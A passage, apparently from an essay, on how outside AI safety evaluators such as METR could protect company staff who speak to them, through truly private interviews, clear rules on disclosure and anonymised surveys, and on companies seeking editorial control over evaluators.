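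Sources, by contrast, need privacy. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, along with timely publication and openness about redactions and limits on access. Of these measures, only private interviews would directly protect someone the company can dismiss. They would have to be private in practice, though. If the evaluator books the meeting through a company calendar and takes notes on a company laptop, the company could find out who spoke and what they said even if no manager attends.

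Staff would also need to know in advance what they may tell an auditor. A company could let them tell embedded evaluators whatever they may tell an internal safety team, so that an employee who answered in good faith couldn't be accused of leaking. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team as colleagues is a partial step towards this. An auditor could also use garbled reports to survey the whole research staff about pressure, which might work with a thousand employees but would be useless with eight selected interviewees.

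Both companies had publicly promised evaluators freedom to publish. The public learned that they had been seeking strict editorial control only because people who knew about the negotiations could speak to Reuters anonymously.
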